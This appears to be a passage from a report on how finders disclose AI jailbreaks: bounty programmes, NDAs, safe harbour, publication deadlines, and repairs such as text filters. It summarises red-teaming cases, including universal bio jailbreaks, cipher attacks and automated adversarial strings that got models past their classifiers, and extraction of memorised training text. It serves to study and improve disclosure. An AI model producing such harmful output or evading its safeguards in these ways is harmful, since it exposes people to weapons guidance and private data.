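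Sexual images of children need different treatment, because possessing or sending them can be a crime even when they are synthetic and serve only as evidence. Few of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined warned people about this. FLARE-AI asks at the start whether a report involves such material and, if it does, stops the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities.

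The finder should also state whether the attack is already public or soon will be. People who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this to decide what to deal with first, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

### Which developers accept jailbreaks

AI developers pay the most for flaws other than jailbreaks. OpenAI offers up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional software flaw. Its Safety Bug Bounty, which opened to the public in March 2026, covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans, but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks can be fixed that neatly, so the exception probably helps few of the people who find them.

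OpenAI pays for jailbreaks that get its models to help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this contest into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them.

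Anthropic runs a similar programme. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that defeats its classifiers and draws detailed answers to a confidential set of biological questions. Participants can test a copy of the latest model and its classifiers for free. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies mention only biology in their announcements. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons may therefore have no bounty to apply for.

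Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports through two routes that require no application. Its public bounty, like OpenAI's, excludes jailbreaks, but the policy of May 2026 gives an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. In July Anthropic added a programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

The table compares the main routes. The terms of the cyber programme and the entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account. A dash means the developer has no known terms for jailbreak reports sent that way.

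| Developer and route | Jailbreaks accepted | NDA | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal, biology | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, biology | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cyberattacks, Claude Fable 5 | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
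| Anthropic, email address for model issues | Any | — | — | — |
| Google, feedback inside the product | Individual answers | — | — | — |
| Meta | Excluded from any bounty | — | — | — |
| SpaceXAI, safety email address | Any, but unpaid | — | — | — |

Google's bounty covers some prompt-based attacks. Longpre and colleagues found that the company defined four categories of these and accepted three, sending content violations elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks, which is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right about how hard the repair is, it could give finders somewhere to send the details without promising a quick fix.

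Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. A user who gives an answer a thumbs-down can label it unsafe but gets no acknowledgement. The form carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Both let a user complain about a particular answer, but the developer's engineers need to know the method that produced it.

### Biology and hacking at Anthropic

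Anthropic's disclosure rules are much stricter for biology jailbreaks than for cyber ones. Participants in the biology programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it. Without express consent, they may not reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or the test questions, the details of the classifiers, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. In the cyber programme, anyone can report a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once the timing is agreed and tell other affected developers, but the programme doesn't pay for reports.

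Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government had just forced Fable 5 off the market over a cyber jailbreak, so Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled such reports well. The timing fits their explanation, but cybersecurity and biology also differ as subjects. When someone publishes a software flaw, defenders can patch their systems, and Anthropic itself argues that defenders usually gain more from publication than attackers do. Nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, and a biology programme also has to give its participants a list of dangerous questions.

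These differences justify keeping the questions and answers secret, but they are a much weaker reason to stop a participant from ever revealing that a universal jailbreak existed or how long Anthropic took to fix it.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Asking a model for forbidden material usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even if the person asking plans to report the result. Security researchers have long sought protection through safe harbours, in which a developer promises not to punish or sue people who test in good faith. Anthropic's public bounty includes one, and a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. But Anthropic wrote those terms for flaws in its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks go to a separate email address, and someone who reports one there can't be sure that either promise applies.

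The safe harbour has other limits. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it promises only not to take legal action, so it can still close the researcher's account. Anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosure, or threatens to publish irresponsibly, loses the protection. A researcher with a publication date in mind should therefore present it as a plan and avoid tying it to money. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and the policy sets no deadline for providing it.

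Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbour for good-faith researchers essential, and cite precedents from other areas. The US Copyright Office lets security researchers bypass technical protections in some circumstances, and initiatives at the OECD and in the European Union favour immunity for those who work within an authorised disclosure process. Developers could start by extending their existing safe harbours to cover jailbreaks reported to the addresses they already provide for such findings. These protections would need conditions, since someone who wanted weapons instructions could claim to be a researcher. Anthropic already requires participants in its bounty to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, and a similar rule for jailbreaks would make it harder to use research as an excuse.

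### Two attempts to report

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) logs his attempts to tell three companies about an attack that drew harmful answers from their models without triggering the classifiers. OpenAI responded best. He used its form for reporting content on 20 May 2026, got replies within days and sent the support staff a full transcript. They thanked him and passed his findings to the teams responsible. Also on 20 May, he sent Google two reports through Gemini's feedback tool, with details and screenshots, but got no reply.

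He first wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and wrote again on 20 May. After receiving no meaningful feedback, he found individual safety researchers' addresses in Anthropic's papers and contacted them. One answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams.

Rivasseau says he found no way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic other than its user-safety address, but the company's bounty policy of 7 May named a different address for jailbreak reports. Anthropic had given the user-safety address for model safety concerns in 2024, so he may have followed an old instruction. Experienced researchers easily make such mistakes. Many of those Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, or which route applied to a given flaw.

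In early June Rivasseau noticed that the Gemini model gave shorter and less harmful answers to his attack. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which no longer allowed a setting that the attack relied on. Rivasseau had recommended that change, and the researcher at Anthropic had assured him that his report went to the teams responsible. He would like to believe that the report contributed to the decision, but he could not tell whether it had. Google did not reply, and a short acknowledgement would have helped him judge whether the company was repairing the flaw or had never read about it.

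Barton-Cooper got even less from xAI. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address that the company's bounty programme lists for problems with models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of a single report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing has to plan as though nobody has read the message.

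He and Gleave suspect that developers may stay silent because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge a report. As evidence that developers worry about liability, the two cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited it, a position OpenAI later retreated from. None of this establishes why xAI did not reply, and the two concede in their essay that an overstretched safety team would result in the same silence.

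If the official address gets no result, a finder can try another route at the same company or look for a member of staff, as Rivasseau did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also had to rely on personal contacts, which most outsiders lack. Keeping a dated record of each attempt is worthwhile. In the Mifare case, the Dutch judge counted the researchers' careful conduct in their favour.

### Going through a third party

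A finder can also report to a coordinator. CERT/CC still coordinates disclosures, accepts reports about any company's systems and lets finders remain anonymous. No vendor controls the process, so none can keep a finding secret indefinitely. CERT/CC cannot make an AI developer cooperate, though, and far fewer AI researchers than software security specialists know about it.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including CERT/CC's, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. However, the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The counts probably overstate the options for someone reporting a jailbreak, because the forms from Anthropic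 and Google, and one of OpenAI's two, were for security vulnerabilities. Some entries are also out of date. Anthropic, for example, has closed its earlier disclosure programme and moved reports to its public bounty.

A finder whose attack works on several companies' models therefore has to fill in several forms. These ranged in length from seven fields, on OpenAI's bounty form, to 53, on one from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one report. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already done harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can fill in up to 30.

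FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models the finder has named. These can include developers, government agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases. The finder chooses among them, and the program sends the report through each recipient's own system or by email. The finder can also download the file and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, to avoid creating a store of unfixed flaws that could be stolen.

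This saves finders a good deal of typing, but it doesn't ensure that recipients read the reports. The researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Their user sessions with security researchers only tested how easily people could fill in the form.

Public registries preserve findings so that other researchers can look them up. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects user-submitted cases involving security, ethics and performance. Longpre and colleagues did not find that it coordinates with other organisations, so a finder who submits a case there should still tell the developer. Mozilla's 0DIN combines a catalogue of jailbreaks with a bug bounty that covers many companies' models. When one jailbreak report led to Fable 5's withdrawal from the market, 0DIN claimed that it already had eleven jailbreaks. 0DIN benefits from appearing to have a large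 collection, and the number means little without a severity grade for each jailbreak.

Developers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has brokered an agreement for its members to share information of this kind. An outsider who reports to one member still depends on that member to pass the finding on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum has also released the first version of a common framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, which should at least help members agree on which findings are urgent.

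### The dispute over NDAs

One argument for NDAs is that they help keep a universal jailbreak private until the developer has fixed it. If the finder publishes it sooner, people who could never have found it themselves can use it immediately. An NDA protects the developer better than the finder's goodwill does. Bounty participants may also learn things that outsiders cannot, such as test questions and details of safeguards. In one earlier bounty, Anthropic let participants attack classifiers it had not yet deployed to the public. Secrecy can make sense even after a fix, since close variations of the jailbreak may still work.

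Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but they object to how much the NDAs cover and how long they last. In computer security, coordinated disclosure usually meant a few months of public silence, during which the finder could still privately warn other affected companies. They quote OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 programme: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's restrictions continue after the flaw is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

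NDAs do the most harm when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Someone who reports it to one company under an NDA may have no clear right to tell the others. If they comply, the other companies' customers remain at risk. NDAs also prevent participants from telling policymakers how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take.

NDAs may also drive away the testers the programmes need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News criticised its NDA, and one who was interested in the work called signing it "a lot to ask". A few forum comments aren't enough to tell how many capable testers stay away. Testers who stay away may post their jailbreaks on social media, and Anthropic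 has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Participants would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. They could tell governments and other affected developers without asking permission. The two also want bounties to run all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI's Bio Bounty now runs all year but still covers only biology.

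These terms would address most of the concerns behind secrecy, since a working prompt is far more useful to an attacker than a general statement that someone found one. Some risk would remain, because a skilled reader can sometimes rebuild a method from a loose description. Developers could address that risk by reviewing drafts for dangerous details, which would give them much less power than a permanent veto. Anthropic's cyber programme will provide some evidence on whether finders keep to agreed dates without an NDA, but it has existed only since July.

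In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, check who is submitting them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would get a limited period to repair their models and could share data for training their classifiers. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would pay the finder a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, help the finder publish, and release figures on how many jailbreaks it had received, how serious they were and how long each repair took.

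A finder would then need to report only once, and telling one company could not take away their right to warn another. But the clearinghouse would hold working attacks on many models at once, making it a target for thieves, and its reports could leak before the flaws were fixed, as CERT/CC's did in 2003. Unless developers first gave them a safe harbour, the identity checks would also exclude people who will report only anonymously, perhaps because they broke a usage policy to find the flaw.

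Funding and participation are harder problems. If developers pay the rewards, they could threaten to withdraw when the clearinghouse rates a finding as more severe than they would like. If only the more careful companies join, the clearinghouse will have little influence over those that now ignore reports. CERT/CC could take on part of the work sooner, since FLARE-AI already sends reports into its process, but it would also need developers to respond.

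## Choosing how long to wait before publishing

A finder who reports an attack and sets a later date for publishing it gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason to fix it promptly. But the longer the finder waits, the more likely an attacker is to find the same flaw and use it against people who don't know they are at risk.

### An economic model of the deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the choice as a game in which a public body, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and the software vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, because engineers have to drop other work, but it reduces customers' losses, because attackers have less time to use the flaw. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for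 society as a whole. The public body can speed up the patch by shortening the secrecy period, but only to a point, because publishing the flaw before the patch is out harms customers.

Arora and colleagues found that the best policy sometimes makes the vendor release its patch on the day of publication. They also found that keeping the flaw secret for longer does not always produce a better patch, and that a vendor can have more time when some users can protect themselves without the patch, for example by switching off the affected function.

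An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose that attackers have a 0.2 per cent chance each day of finding a flaw on their own, or about 16 per cent over 90 days. If they find it, they keep the flaw secret and break into 20 computers a day. After publication, many more attackers join in, and there are 100 break-ins a day until the patch arrives. The developer works faster under a shorter deadline, and needs 30 days plus half the length of the deadline to produce the patch. The patch stops all attacks immediately.

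Let *m* be the number of days until the patch or publication, whichever comes first, and *d* the number of days by which the patch comes after publication. Then

expected break-ins = 20 × [*m* − (1 − e^(−0.002 × *m*)) / 0.002] + 100 × *d*

The part in square brackets is the average number of days for which attackers have the flaw while everyone else is waiting.

| Deadline (days) | Patch ready (day) | Break-ins before publication | Break-ins after publication | Total |
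|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 45 | 18 | 1,500 | 1,518 |
| 60 | 60 | 69 | 0 | 69 |
| 90 | 75 | 107 | 0 | 107 |
| 180 | 120 | 266 | 0 | 266 |

A sixty-day deadline is best here because the patch is ready exactly when the details come out. With a longer deadline, the developer works more slowly and attackers have more time to find the flaw. A deadline that is too short does far more damage than one that is too long, though this assumes that publication multiplies attacks.

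If attackers are ten times as likely to find the flaw, at 2 per cent a day, the 60-day total rises to about 500 and the 90-day total to about 720. A 30-day deadline would still be worse than either, at about 1,650, because the developer would still miss it by 15 days. In this example, the 30-day deadline becomes the better choice only if repairs also get faster. If the developer needs 15 days plus half the deadline, it can meet a 30-day deadline, and the total falls to about 150, compared with about 310 for 60 days.

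In the original example, waiting 60 days prevented 3,000 break-ins because the patch arrived in the meantime. If no patch is possible, publication leads to 100 break-ins a day indefinitely, whether the finder waits 60 days or 600. Each further day of silence postpones those break-ins, so on these numbers never publishing the details is better than any deadline. A finder who still wants to publish needs a reason that the example leaves out, such as giving users the chance to stop relying on the system.

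### Evidence from software

One assumption in the model is that publication makes vendors work faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and a colleague tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) by comparing how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the details became public, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors.

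This is good evidence that publicity matters, but the flaws were not chosen for publication at random. Some may have become public because a patch was nearly ready or because attacks had begun, and either would also speed up the patch's release. The comparison also measures the effect of actual publication, while a deadline is supposed to work earlier, through the threat of it. How well that threat works depends on whether the developer believes the finder.

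Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras measured attacks before and after software flaws were disclosed in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They used antivirus records from 11 million computers to look up when files known to exploit each flaw first appeared. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used that early. These attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

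Secrecy therefore didn't protect the people targeted during those ten months, and publication exposed many more. But the study only looked at flaws that attackers already knew about, so it can't show what happens when only one honest researcher knows about a flaw. Vendors also often release the patch and the details together, and attackers can learn from either, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from the published details.

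Researchers disagree more about how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined about 200 working exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. For Android, it estimated a rate of about 20 per cent within 90 days.

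If a thousand flaws were kept private for 90 days, about 14 would be rediscovered at the RAND rate and about 200 at the Android rate. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of flaws. The owners of a private collection want exploits that will last, so they probably prefer flaws that are hard to find. Browsers and Android attract many bounty hunters, who often use similar tools on the same code. A finder looking at a popular product should therefore lean towards the higher estimate. Neither study counted attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, although their number matters most when setting a deadline. Both studies are also older than the AI tools that now search for flaws.

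### Deadlines get shorter

Those tools have led several organisations to change their deadlines. Until November 2026, under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch, then withheld the details for another 30 days while users installed it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped both the extra 30 days and its 14-day grace period, and will publish on a fixed day whether or not a patch exists. The deadline will then fall to 30 days in two steps.

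Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines that November for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if they are making progress. For flaws under active attack, the company aims for seven days, with a possible extension of another seven. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic intends to bring in an outside coordinator.

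GNOME, which develops a Linux desktop, moved earlier in the year. OpenAI took the opposite approach. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default because complex flaws may need longer collaboration, though OpenAI reserved the right to publish.

| Organisation | Reports covered | Deadline | Full details after a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Until November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days later |
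| Project Zero | From November 2026 | 90 days | No extra wait after the deadline |
| Project Zero | From 2 February 2027 | 60 days | No extra wait after the deadline |
| Project Zero | From 3 January 2028 | 30 days | No extra wait after the deadline |
| Anthropic | Before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 45 days later |
| Anthropic | From 1 January 2027 | 30 or 45 days | 30 days later |
| GNOME | From 1 August 2026 | 30 days | As soon as the fix is complete |
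| OpenAI | Policy of June 2025 | None by default | No fixed wait |

For comparison, CERT/CC's limit in 2000 was 45 days.

Project Zero and Anthropic both argue that rediscovery has become more likely. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Anthropic adds that models can now help write the fixes. Its argument depends on both claims, as the worked example showed, and it has a commercial interest in the second. As reported, neither organisation's announcement gives a figure for the new rediscovery rate. Anthropic is well placed to publish one, since it could count how often maintainers reply that they have already heard about a flaw.

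Project Zero has another reason for dropping the extra month. A patch shows attackers which code has changed, and AI models can now use that to write a working exploit very quickly. The team assumes this happens instantly, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If so, holding back the details for a month mainly keeps them from defenders. Anthropic still keeps a 30-day gap so users can install the fix. Its policy is defensible if many attackers cannot yet work from the patch alone, but the number of such attackers is falling.

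The two also treat severity differently. Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, arguing that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. In the worked example, multiplying all the damage by ten would still leave the best date at 60 days. But developers can put more people on a severe flaw, and the 2010 study found that they do respond to severity, so a shorter deadline for the worst flaws may be realistic. A weakness of Anthropic's version is that Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who rates a high-severity flaw as medium gets 15 more days.

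### The maintainers' objections

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings ahead of worse flaws reported by people who allowed more time. A developer with many open reports can meet one deadline by neglecting the others, which is a serious objection to the economic model because it covers only one flaw at a time.

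The queue of vulnerability reports is growing quickly. Jeremy Stanley (2026), writing on the oss-security mailing list, described an unending stream of reports from researchers using language models. According to ITPro, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for 2025. ITPro also quoted Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, who expected that if the pressure continued, "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up".

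Some people on the oss-security list favoured immediate publication because another model might find the same flaw the next day. Lucas Holt (2026) replied that attackers scan large, popular projects much more than small ones, so nobody may be looking for a flaw in a small project, even if it could be found. He didn't expect 90 days' notice but wanted a few days, because he has to test a fix before releasing it, even if an AI wrote it. His point about small projects is consistent with the gap between the two rediscovery estimates, and it suggests that a single deadline doesn't suit all software equally well.

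GNOME's experience supports a shorter wait. According to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*, GNOME's security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, found that maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or did not fix it within 90 days. The last two months of the old deadline therefore produced almost no fixes. Catanzaro rejected immediate publication as too hard on maintainers. A deadline also needs someone to track reports and publish them on time. Catanzaro planned to stop tracking new reports from November, and nobody had taken over the job when he announced the change.

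By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12 per cent (running total in Anthropic (2026)). These figures don't measure how many maintainers miss the deadline, because many of the reports may have been recent and Anthropic may not know of every patch. But if most flaws are still unpatched after 30 days, Anthropic will have to publish thousands of unpatched flaws or delay publication past its deadlines.

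An early analysis by VulnCheck found ten flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without appearing on its public list. In November the company said it was giving maintainers 30 more days on critical and high-severity flaws that had passed the limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The extension probably protected users, since publication would have exposed them, but it also teaches maintainers that the date can move. Project Zero's fixed deadline had originally solved that problem.

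### What 90 days achieves for a jailbreak

None of these policies sets a deadline for jailbreaks. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software and generally excludes outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own systems. People who find jailbreaks often use the 90-day deadline anyway.

One team found an attack that got image-reading models to answer harmful requests. The researchers tested four models and reported the attack to OpenAI and Google, which make the two closed models. They offered both companies the full technical details, their results and a proposed defence, and suggested keeping the attack private until the proceedings of ACM CCS 2026, a computer security conference, came out. They described this as a window of about 90 days and were willing to adjust it. When they revised their paper, they were still waiting for replies.

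The conference opened on 15 November, according to ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* (2026), so a 90-day window would have started in mid-August. But the first version of the paper, which explained the method, had been online since February, so attackers could read about the attack for about six months before the window opened. The proposed embargo could not make it secret again. The team withheld its working code and said it would keep doing so regardless of the date. That decision probably slowed attackers more than the 90-day window.

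The date also had no connection with a fix, since a conference publishes its proceedings on the same day whether the developer needs two weeks or a year. A fixed date can still put pressure on a developer, and researchers need one because their careers depend on publication. In this case the pressure was weak because the companies had little left to keep from the public. The researchers argued that withholding the work would only delay better defences. That is a reasonable argument for publishing, and also an argument for telling the developers before February.

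Fixing a jailbreak differs from patching software that users install themselves. When a developer changes a model or safety classifier on its own servers, every user gets the change at once, so nobody needs a month to install it. Attackers also don't receive a patch they could analyze to find the weakness. Project Zero's argument for publishing details promptly after a patch is therefore weaker for jailbreaks, especially if close variations still work.

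Some repairs may also take much less than 90 days. Anthropic had its new classifier for the Amazon technique ready within 19 days. Other developers may not match that, since this was only one technique and Anthropic's newest public model was off the market at the time. But it suggests that 30 days can be enough when a classifier can recognise the attack. Retraining the model itself may take much longer.

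How much waiting helps depends on how many other jailbreaks attackers have. If they can easily find another, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account suggests, neither blocking one nor changing when it is published affects the danger much. Waiting helps most with an unusual method that few people would find and that the developer can block in all its variants.

Waiting also helps only the developers who know about the attack, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share reports by default. A developer who first hears of the attack on publication day has had no time to respond, however long the finder waited for the others. The waiting period should therefore start when the last affected developer receives a usable report.

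Finders could also put some pressure on the developer before the deadline. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but gave no technical details (Willis, 2025). A jailbreak finder could make a similar announcement unless an NDA forbids it. Attackers would learn little from it, since they already assume that AI models have jailbreaks, but customers could ask the developer what it was doing about the jailbreak.

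The most useful question to ask in the report is whether the developer can repair the flaw, and by when. If the developer gives a credible plan, the finder can set a publication date that fits it, perhaps 30 days away with one short extension. If the developer says that no repair is possible, the finder should stop waiting and decide whether to publish the details at all. Silence is harder to interpret. The developer may be working on a repair without saying so, as Google may have been when Rivasseau noticed Gemini's answers change. The finder can check by running the attack again before the publication date.

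## Repairing the flaw and testing the repair

When a finder reruns a reported attack and it fails, the developer may have removed the underlying weakness or may only have blocked the finder's wording. The finder can't tell which from outside. The developer can block the exact text, train a safety classifier on examples, retrain the model or redesign the system around it. Retraining and redesign address more of the weakness than a text filter does, but they take longer and need more information from the report.

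### Blocking the exact text

The quickest repair is a filter that rejects the reported prompt, or a distinctive part of it. The developer needs only a copy of the prompt and doesn't have to change the model. The filter also rejects few harmless requests, because hardly anyone else would type the same text. But it fails as soon as an attacker finds a new wording.

That mattered less while people wrote jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that hand-written jailbreaks took a lot of effort to design and that developers could often patch them easily. Their attack removed most of that effort by using a program to generate strings of characters that got chatbots to answer harmful requests. They developed the method on open-weight models, but it also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

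The team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI only days before publishing, according to Metz (2023) in the New York Times. It printed some of the strings and held back others. Zou and colleagues expected the printed strings to stop working, but Zico Kolter, one of the team, told Metz that you could quickly create as many new ones as you wanted. A developer who blocked the published strings would therefore have stopped only the people who copied them. The paper left open whether anyone could fix the underlying problem, and researchers had by then failed for nearly a decade to prevent similar attacks on image-recognition systems.

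The best-protected models now have several further layers of defence, but text filters still have the same limits. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models against publicly known jailbreak techniques. They mostly rewrote the prompts they found online, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated versions. A technique often still worked after the original wording of the prompt had stopped working. They left out automated searches like the 2023 one because of the cost, but noted that such searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

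### The ChatGPT training data case

A case from 2023 shows how a filter can leave the underlying flaw in place. Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. ChatGPT seemed to do this rarely. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an odd but simple request made it stop behaving like a chatbot and emit training text about 150 times as often as usual. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than ten thousand passages, which they confirmed were training text by matching them against nine terabytes of text from the web. Some of the output contained real contact details.

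According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), one of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July, and on 31 July they realised the text was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90 days. Other people had seen the same behaviour by early August without recognising the training data in it, so part of the finding was public before the waiting period began.

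In the post, the researchers distinguished the exploit, which was their request, from the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised much of its training data and that an unusual input could bypass its chatbot training. OpenAI could easily train the model to refuse that request, or filter out similar prompts, but a quite different request might reach the same data. The researchers compared such a patch to a firewall that stops a known attack on a database by dropping every message containing a certain phrase, without fixing the badly written program behind it.

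OpenAI chose a filter. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging the published request as a violation of its terms of service. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, found in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI was rejecting the simplest form of the request around the time the attack was published. In January 2024 they found that a slightly altered form got past the filter and still produced memorised text from GPT-3.5. It also worked on the newer GPT-4.

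They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days and confirmed the flaw, but by 29 January the engineers saw that the filter was rejecting the altered form too. A developer can evidently extend a filter within days. But OpenAI had the draft for three months before publication, long enough for its staff to try small changes to the request. They either didn't try any or missed one that two outsiders found within six weeks of publication.

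The filter left the memorised text inside the model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other popular models. The 2023 version had described one attack on ChatGPT. This supports the team's warning that the same data could be reached in other ways.

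Later models have the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four companies' models to reproduce whole books. Their best run on each model recovered, almost word for word, 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4 per cent from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak. The researchers chose books that they expected models to have memorised, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered a tenth of the text or less.

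Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all except xAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app by late November, but the researchers do not attribute this to their report. Withdrawing a model ends the problem only for that model, because its successor may have been trained on the same books. A filter cannot reduce how much a model memorises, so removing the weakness would mean training a model that memorises less.

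### Training a classifier on examples

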